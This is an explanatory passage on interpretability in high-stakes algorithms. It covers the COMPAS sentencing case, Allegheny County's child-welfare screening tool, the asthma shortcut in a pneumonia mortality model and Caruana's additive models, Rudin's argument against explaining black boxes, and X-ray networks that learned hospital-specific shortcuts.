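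Giving reasons for a sentence is harder when nobody in the courtroom understands the score. The *Loomis* court avoided this problem by requiring other reasons that would support the sentence without COMPAS. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a court may consider the score but may not rely on it. But if the other reasons are enough, it is unclear what considering the score adds. The trial judge later stated that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it, and the higher court accepted this. Nobody can test that claim, because the judge cannot decide the case again without having seen the score.

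Justice Abrahamson went further in a separate opinion, writing that a judge who considers a risk score must discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also said her own court had been poorly equipped to do this. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works, but "few answers were available". She thought the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy.

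The defendant has the strongest claim to the details. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the United States Supreme Court overturned a death sentence based partly on a confidential report, because the defendant had no chance to deny or explain what was in it. Loomis compared his case to Gardner's. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin called the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had seen the same pages. Neither side had an advantage over the other, but a defendant who sees only the inputs and the result can deny a fact without being able to show how much it counted.

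With the PSA, the defendant's lawyer in the worked example could point out that the missed hearing raised the score from 3 to 4 and produce a hospital record for that day. One of the eight judges said they wanted this kind of help in court, where lawyers could supply the background. If they knew which fact had changed the recommendation, they would know what to ask about. They would not use counterfactuals to second-guess the formula across cases.

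## Social workers and the child-welfare score in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool is an open formula, a weighted sum rather than a deep neural network, and anyone can read how the county built it. It has many more inputs than the Public Safety Assessment, which a defence lawyer can check by hand because it has only nine inputs and a published table of points. When staff use the Allegheny tool to decide about a family, they see only a score or a warning, with no explanation of why that family received it.

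The process starts when someone, often a teacher, a doctor or a relative, reports a concern about a child. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. The county decides what to do with the rest, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85 per cent of the total. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how staff handle these reports:

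1. A call screener records the allegations and looks up the children and adults involved in the county's linked records, which include child welfare, jail, court and birth records.
2. The screener runs the tool. For each child, it estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It then converts this probability to a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5 per cent of cases.
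3. The screen shows only the highest score among the children. If that score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under about 16, the words "High-Risk Protocol" replace the number and the report defaults to an investigation. A low-risk label recommends no investigation when the scores are low and none of the children is very young.
4. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. A supervisor who overrides the high-risk default has to justify this in writing.

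The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports more than 80 screening decisions a day, so nobody has long to study a family's records. Screeners get the least information when the tool's recommendation is strongest, because they see a high-risk label instead of the numerical score.

### Choosing between four models

The first version of the tool used logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that FICO has used for credit scores. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) compared this method with three alternatives for the second version. They used 45,801 records of children whose cases the county had investigated, each with 451 facts about the child, family and report. They trained the models on about 70 per cent of the records and tested them on the rest.

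Logistic regression multiplies each fact x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w1x1 + … + wnxn))

LASSO produces a formula of the same form, but its training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|w1| + … + |wn|), where λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. The penalty pushes the weights of less useful variables to exactly zero, and here it left 126 of the 451 variables. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 500. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, 1,000 here, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

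| Result on the test records | Logistic regression | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.640 | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Reports flagged as high-risk | 23.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Flagged reports followed by a removal | 35.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| Removals that the flag had picked out | 39.3% | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |

The AUC measures ranking, as it does for the risk scores used in court, and the differences between LASSO and the two tree methods are well within the margin of error. The tree methods picked out three or four points more of the removals, but they also flagged more families. (The text that accompanies these figures puts the share of LASSO's flagged reports followed by a removal at around 43 per cent, and doesn't explain the difference.)

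The county chose LASSO. Vaithianathan and colleagues say their main criteria were accuracy among high-risk cases and similar accuracy for Black and other children. With LASSO, flagged Black children were 3.10 times as likely to be removed as unflagged Black children, and the ratio for other children was 3.20. With XGBoost, the ratios were further apart, at 2.54 and 3.33. Maintenance was another reason, because the tool draws on many databases that change over time, and engineers can check and repair a set of weights more easily than a thousand linked trees.

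As with the three rules that matched COMPAS, a simpler model was almost as accurate as a more complex one. The comparison didn't include a deep network, which might have done better. The stated reasons for preferring a simpler model include benefits to the engineers who maintain the tool, but not to the screeners who have to interpret its scores.

### An open formula and an unexplained case

The county published a list of the 126 variables and gives out the weights on request. Someone with the weights and a child's data could do the multiplications in about two minutes, at one a second. But when Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, they found that most knew very little about how the tool worked. One screener asked the interviewer what information it used.

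The county deliberately withheld information about the tool from its staff because the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who understood it might enter data to get the score they wanted. The worry was reasonable, but withholding information didn't remove the risk. One worker who believed, correctly, that the type of allegation affects the score avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them.

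The workers had no explanation of the scores, so they investigated the tool themselves. They guessed scores before running it and discussed surprising ones with colleagues. Some ran it with a family member left out, then again with that person included. Changing the input this way is an intervention, but the workers could do little of it without making the official record inaccurate.

The workers often guessed correctly which facts affected the score but misjudged how. Several thought that a report with more people on it always gets a higher score. More parents and alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but more children lower it. One screener told the researchers that the current allegations made no difference, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score go up. Another worker compared using the tool to "religious faith", and a supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7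 with no apparent change in the data.

Screeners wanted to know the reasons for a score because they often had information the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of the father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, a long series of reports came from separated parents who kept reporting each other. A screener who knows that such records account for most of a score has good reason to discount it, but discounting a score that comes from something else could be a serious mistake. One screener asked for just "the top three things influencing the score".

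Each fact's contribution to a weighted sum is easy to compute. It is the fact's weight times the difference between this child's value and a reference value, such as the average. But a correct list of contributions can still confuse people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each earlier report adds 0.2 to the sum, that the average child in the database has five earlier reports, and that this child has three. The contribution is 0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4, so the screener would read that three earlier reports make the child safer. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes this problem with Sibyl, an interface that explains scores to child-welfare screeners, and warns that screeners may stop trusting a model that is working correctly. If the reference were a child with no earlier reports, the contribution would be +0.6. Both numbers are right, and the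 designer has to choose which comparison the screener needs.

The variables also overlap. The tool separately counts a child's reports in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, so a report from last month enters the sum three times. A list of the top three factors could then reflect only that one report. To avoid this, the designer would have to group related variables first. Condensing a deep network's many steps into a few that people understand is a larger version of the same problem.

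Workers and supervisors also had problems that better explanations would not have solved. Some workers said they went along with the tool against their own judgement because an analytics team tracked how often they overrode it. Supervisors found the written justifications tedious, and some staff had stopped sending feedback because all they got back was an explanation of why the score was right.

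### When the scores were wrong

A technical fault in the first version of the tool let researchers study how workers respond to wrong scores when nobody has told them about the error. Some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a family's history, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete data. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made through the end of 2017.

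Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. The difference was larger among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators, who don't see the scores, then opened a case for services in more than half of these underestimated reports and in 15 per cent of the others. So the workers had good reason to take the underestimated reports more seriously than the displayed score suggested.

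They were less successful at correcting for displayed scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that two things helped the workers. They could still hear the allegations and read the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not, and they had learned to do the job without a score. The lack of any explanation on the screen could have helped or hurt. A list of inputs might have revealed the fault, because a worker would have seen a zero next to a family with a long history. But it might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records, and they would then have missed more.

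The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. A screener who sees six earlier reports in the records and sends an investigator will agree with the correct score, which is based on the same records, even without realizing that the displayed score is wrong. Because the study compares decisions, it cannot show whether the workers noticed the errors. Either way, the protection came from workers who had a second source of information and knew how to use it. That experience may be disappearing, as at least four of the nine screeners had never worked without the tool when Kawakami and colleagues did their interviews.

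### Removal from home stands in for harm

Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. According to the published method, the score estimates the likelihood of a court-ordered removal from home. These events differ because some children suffer harm that nobody discovers, and caseworkers and judges can remove a child by mistake.

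The designers chose removal as the outcome to predict because it is on record, while true rates of maltreatment are very hard to determine. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that such a model may predict how the system responds to a family instead of the danger to the child. They checked the scores against hospital records using odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. Children with a high-risk report had higher odds of a later hospital visit for injury (1.73), for injury from abuse (1.46) and for a suicide-related reason (1.71).

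As a control, they looked at cancer, which neglect should not affect. The ratio for all children was 1.23, which could easily be due to chance, so they concluded that the tool picks out only abuse-related injuries. But among children who are not Black, the ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly above the 1.60 for injury from abuse, and unlikely to be due to chance. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the score partly detects poor health or frequent contact with hospitals. The link with injuries was also weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). The score is related to real harm, but less closely and less specifically than the word "harm" on the web page implies.

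Even an accurate prediction of removal wouldn't identify a cause that a worker could act on. The 126 variables include whether the mother smoked before pregnancy, whether Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the birth, how poor the neighbourhood is, and whether the report came in the morning. Changing the recorded time of the call would change the score, so the time is a cause of the score, but calling later in the day wouldn't make the child any safer.

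Workers also assess something different from what the tool predicts. Screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they look for threats to a child's safety now or soon, while the score covers two years. One supervisor described teenagers who were reported only for missing school but scored high because of old records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did, but that the workers were trying to achieve something else. An override can therefore look like an error in the statistics even when it was sensible given the worker's aim.

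### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on harm itself comes from a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. A random draw for each household determined whether the team discussing a report could see a score from 1 to 20. The score again predicted removal within two years. Its designers had also considered random forests and XGBoost but chose LASSO, this time so that the tool would run faster. Teams of about five social workers decided together, and no score triggered an investigation by default.

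Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. A single trial with a result this close to the threshold needs repeating. Still, the trial measured children's health directly, and the teams achieved the improvement without investigating more families overall.

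The score appears to have helped even though it came without an explanation and part of its formula was undisclosed. Workers knew what kinds of information went into the score and what it predicted, but not why a particular child's score was high or low. The full list of candidate variables is public, but under an agreement between the designers and the county, the variables LASSO selected are not. In that respect, the formula was less open than Allegheny's.

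Grimon and Mills found that teams with the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. The teams did not investigate more children with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. Judging from notes of their discussions, the teams seem to have relied on the score to summarise the family's past and paid more attention to what had changed and to the new allegation, which was not an input to the tool. This interpretation of the notes is less certain than the effect on hospital visits.

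Grimon and Mills also suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help, while the tool estimated only the level of risk. In an invented example, one child has a 40 per cent risk of removal, but the family is already under close supervision, so another visit would change nothing. Another child has a 10 per cent risk, which a visit would reduce to 2 per cent. The first child gets the higher score, although a visit would help the second more. A worker who understood the model's weights still wouldn't learn this from them, because the model is trained to predict removals rather than the effect of a visit.

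### Racial gaps before and after the tool

Critics of such tools worry most about race. Over half of the reports to Allegheny County involve a Black child, though 13.5 per cent of the population is Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues published an evaluation in July 2026 that uses county records from 2010 to 2020. The article discloses that two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract to the county and continue to work with it.

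The evaluation compares how decisions changed for the two groups of families:

effect on the gap = (change for reports involving Black children) − (change for reports involving white children)

Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards, and by 3.1 points among reports with the same score. These estimates measure the tool's effect only if the two rates would have moved in parallel without it. Other efforts to reduce disparities at the same time would break that assumption.

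For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues also used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county must investigate them all and the score plays no part. The gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent, relative to the change in that group. This is weaker evidence than the result for investigations because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

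The gap in investigations narrowed most in the high-risk group, where it fell by 6.0 points. That reduction lasted, while the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then widened again. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit much of the effect to the default, which applies the same rule to every family above the threshold, whether or not screeners understand the score. They also report fewer missed cases in both groups, meaning reports that staff closed but that were followed by a removal within six months. Because this measure and the tool both use removal as their standard, any bias in removals would affect both.

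An evaluation the county commissioned from Stanford researchers gives some outside support. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) studied the LASSO version and found that racial differences generally narrowed but did not disappear. They caution that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from that of new policies introduced with it, or know what would have happened without COVID-19.

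Cheng and colleagues calculated that following the first version of the tool automatically would have produced a 20-point gap in investigation rates, and that workers reduced it to 9 points. They compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers using the tool with workers alone, so both findings can be true. Decisions were less unequal when workers used the tool than they would have been with either one alone, which is a strong argument against automating the decision.

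### The critics and the county

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises an analysis by Gerchick and colleagues, who object that the tool makes families "risky by association". Because the highest score in the household counts for everyone, adding one person with a long record can change the decision. A screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a mother with no history whose report became an automatic investigation after staff added the father, who had children with other women. Using the highest score also explains why the tool flags about 24 per cent of reports when only 15 per cent of children score 18 to 20. Gerchick and colleagues argue that design decisions like this are policy choices made without democratic oversight. Their argument has merit, because no accuracy figure can determine whether a family should be judged by its riskiest member, and publishing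 the weights informs people about the choice but gives them no say in it.

The county replies that people should compare the tool with what came before. According to the Department of Human Services, screeners working without it investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That comparison is partly circular because it uses the tool's own scores to define risk, but the evaluations suggest that decisions improved. The department also says that many objections from parents, lawyers and social workers in discussion groups did not appear justified, and that the participants hadn't seen the evidence on racial gaps. Some objections, such as the view that the money would do more good if it went to families, don't depend on that evidence.

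The county deserves credit for letting researchers watch its staff at work and for disclosing the technical fault. In 2024, the department acknowledged that its staff understood little about how the tool calculates scores. It planned training for new screeners, individual feedback on overrides, and possibly several scores for different outcomes. Its listed plans did not include explanations of individual scores, though these would be fairly simple to produce with the model it chose.

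Caseworkers and parents, like screeners and supervisors, might want an explanation of the score. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that caseworkers sometimes complain about having to investigate families who were sent to them only because of the high-risk label. The supervisor finds these referrals hard to explain because caseworkers don't see the score. Hiding the score stops it from influencing what caseworkers conclude about a family, but it also means they can't tell the parents what part it played in the visit.

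## A pneumonia network judged too risky to use

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its predictions could have helped doctors decide which low-risk patients to treat at home, which is cheaper and avoids hospital infections. The network was their most accurate model, but they judged it too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead, even though they had built the network themselves and could look at every weight. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, later described the decision with new colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

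### A small lead in accuracy

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom died. One method was a neural network with about 600 weights, tiny by today's standards. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they took the patients it rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, whether the researchers took the safest 10 per cent or the safest 60 per cent.

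Caruana and colleagues report that the network's AUC, the measure of ranking used for the court and child-welfare scores, was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these records. They also report a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, from a second dataset. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that dataset, which covers 2,287 patients, 686 of them in the test set. The models there predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Oddly, logistic regression scored 0.829 after training on 800 patients but only 0.774 after training on all 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. A simple Bayes model, which treats each finding as separate evidence, scored 0.854, too close to the network's 0.863 for the test to distinguish them.

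So the researchers lost little accuracy by rejecting the network, provided they chose a good alternative. Small gains in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money. The 2005 paper estimated that following the network's advice would cut admissions from 59 to 43 per cent of patients and save about 1.5 billion dollars a year in American emergency departments. That estimate assumes patients the network would send home would do as well there as they had in hospital.

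### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. On one of the pneumonia datasets, it found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Asthma therefore affected survival in two opposite ways:

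- asthma → more dangerous pneumonia → higher risk of death
- asthma → earlier and more intensive care → lower risk of death

The second effect was larger. The models' inputs described patients on arrival but not their later treatment, so the benefit of intensive care appeared in the models as an effect of asthma.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. If nearly all of them get intensive care, p(death | asthma) in the records is about 0.05, well below the average of 0.11. A model that learns this correctly will classify these patients as low-risk, but that prediction is accurate only as long as doctors don't act on it by sending them home. If they do, the risk becomes p(death | asthma, do(home)) = 0.25.

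The researchers knew their data had this weakness. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained rules on the larger dataset, which contains only hospital patients. They warned that using such rules to choose home treatment means assuming that patients who do well in hospital would not do worse at home. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals could not reveal the mistake. Those patients had received the same care, so the asthma rule would have improved the test score. A trial that sent patients home at random would have supplied the missing evidence, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical.

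Asthma led to better care and therefore to fewer deaths, so it is not a shortcut in the strict sense. Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana considers it good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but thinks it needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions.

### What else the network might have learned

The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have corrected the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients. But they worried about errors they hadn't found. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get intensive care, for instance, and a network that learned to rate them as low-risk would recommend sending them home. The network was more accurate than the rules, so it might have picked up harmful patterns that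 the rules had missed.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues wrote that the network had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, but in his 2017 slides Caruana wrote "probably". Anyone with the network could have checked whether it had by switching the asthma entry in the test patients' files and running them again. Repeating this for all 46 facts about each patient would have been quick and would have caught any single fact with a strange overall effect. Combinations are harder to check because there are 15,180 triples alone, and a doctor would have to judge whether each result made medical sense. The researchers were right to be cautious, but they could have learned more about the network than the usual account suggests.

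The rule-based models weren't so easy to read either. Each model in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules, so a reader could easily have missed the rule about asthma. When rules disagreed, a weighted vote decided the outcome.

### One curve for each fact

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, a method that dates from the 1980s. An additive model replaces logistic regression's single weight for each fact with a curve, and their version also includes a few pairs of facts:

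log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the predicted risk of death, β0 is a baseline, f_j is the curve for fact j, and f_ij is a surface, drawn as a heat map, for facts i and j together. The training procedure first fitted the curves, then ranked all 1,035 pairs by how much they would improve the predictions and kept ten, which made 56 graphs in all. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so it recovered most of the network's lead.

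Anyone can work out a prediction by reading a number off each graph and adding them up. The baseline is about −2.20, which corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent, and being 86 years old adds 0.35. Suppose that having asthma subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure) and that the patient's other scores add up to zero. As in logistic regression, p = 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns the total into a risk:

| Asthma curve | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
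|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.3) | −2.15 | 10.5% |
| Deleted (0) | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Redrawn by a doctor (+0.3) | −1.55 | 17.6% |

A doctor who sees the asthma graph can delete it or redraw it without changing the rest of the model. But the doctor can't determine from the records how high to draw the new curve, because they contain no comparable patients who stayed at home.

The graphs also showed patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care. Risk was also lower when nobody had measured a patient's blood urea, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

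Caruana advises leaving suspicious variables in the data during training and editing their curves afterwards. If asthma were left out, the model could learn the same pattern through related variables such as wheezing, where it would be harder to find and remove.

Additive models can also become hard to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each. It was as accurate as the best black box they tried, but it had more than 4,000 graphs. To explain a single patient's risk, they list the graphs that add most to it. One patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. Such a list explains an individual prediction well, but it doesn't help anyone search the whole model for another problem like the one with asthma.

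Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces for pairs of variables are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know, and proposes restricting each surface to a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, the restricted models were nearly as accurate as the unrestricted ones. Pairs also create an identifiability problem, because part of the effect of age can be assigned to either the age curve or the surface for age and cancer without changing the predictions. Caruana and colleagues sensibly fit the single curves first, but what a doctor sees on the age graph depends partly on that choice.

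### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, thinks nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model would do. Most people who want to make black boxes acceptable propose adding a post-hoc explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it.

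Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog, so they don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

Rudin also points out that people often have to combine a score with information the model lacks. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. The screeners in Allegheny County had the same difficulty when they knew that a father with a long record was in jail.

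The objection to imitating a black box with a second model is strong, but it doesn't apply when someone changes the asthma entry and reruns the network itself. The result is faithful to the network, but it covers only the changes that person thought to try. An interpretable model lets people look for errors without guessing in advance where they are, which is a better reason to prefer one than the objection to imitations.

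### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The case for interpretable models would be weaker if they made more mistakes. Caruana and colleagues begin their paper by saying that people must often trade accuracy for intelligibility. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models revealed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

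Recent evidence on data in tables mostly supports her. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more columns, though their advantage shrank over the years. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model that includes pairs of columns on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. The study also tested models on whole regions of the data that had been left out of training in 40 datasets, and the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method based on many decision trees. This matters in medicine, where a model will be used on patients unlike those in its training data. However, the additive model includes a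 surface for every pair of columns, far more than anyone would inspect, so these results don't show that a readable version would do as well.

Some simple models do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven tables, using a score that weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on one table (0.701 against 0.716) but fell far behind on another (0.358 against 0.974). A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that second table, so logistic regression's low score had more to do with the choice of interpretable model than with interpretability itself. But on a third table, the best model the paper classes as interpretable scored 0.878 against XGBoost's 0.942, a gap that could matter a great deal if the predictions were about patients.

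Images and text are different because a single pixel or word means little on its own. Caruana illustrates the difficulty with the parity task. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither input predicts the answer alone, so a separate curve for each is useless and the model needs both together. With three inputs, it needs all three. The meaning of a pixel similarly depends on its neighbours, and the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes the success of additive models on tables to the lack of such spatial or sequential structure, and notes that these models lose accuracy where complex combinations dominate.

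Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. This claim is weaker than the one about tables, since a network with some readable parts is still much harder to understand than a sum of 56 graphs. Researchers have begun to build language models meant to be interpretable, but the most capable language models are ordinary deep networks. A hospital that predicts deaths from a table of test results should therefore have to justify using a black box, but a hospital that wants software to read X-rays has no equally accurate additive model to use instead.

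### Recognising a wrong curve

The asthma graph correctly explains the model's output, but a doctor still has to know why asthma patients survived to see the danger. Researchers are trying to get causal answers directly from tables of data. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated data to estimate how much changing each column would change the outcome. Its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 in simple simulations, but at 0.74 in simulations with hidden common causes.

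Even a perfect tool of this kind would not have caught the asthma error. Asthma did reduce deaths under the hospitals' usual care, so the tool would have confirmed the pattern. Doctors needed to know the effect of sending a patient home, which the data did not record.

The asthma pattern was easy to spot because it contradicts what doctors know, but other patterns are less obvious. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or that the jump may be an accident of the data. If older patients died more often because they got less care, the curve would show a high risk at old age, which doctors would expect anyway.

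## X-ray networks that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Doctors could find the asthma error in the pneumonia model because asthma had its own graph. A typical X-ray network takes in 50,176 pixels and has no such graphs. In 2018 and 2020, two teams reported that such networks had learned to recognise where an image came from. The networks' opacity was inherent and not due to secrecy, since both teams had trained the networks themselves and had the weights, code and images. The teams still had to run experiments to find out what the networks relied on, and they found only some of it.

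### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a standard image network with nearly seven million weights on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

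The network scored higher on the combined pictures than on either set alone, where it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. This was because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai pictures carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH pictures. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai, and 80 per cent of the others came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scored 0.861.

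To follow that rule, a network must be able to tell which hospital a picture came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH pictures and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the small metal marker that staff place on a patient to show left or right, which differs between hospitals. Covering the markers would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, about 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95 per cent certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression could be responsible.

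A network that can identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use it to predict pneumonia, as the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. Zech and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment on the training data. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and always with 5 per cent pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

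| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on X-rays from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had more pneumonia.

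Training on a single hospital may not avoid the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the emergency department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 pictures from two sources

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out how they made their predictions (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection drawn largely from figures in scientific articles, and their 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent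 difference between the two collections, however trivial, therefore predicted the disease perfectly, a problem the researchers call worst-case confounding.

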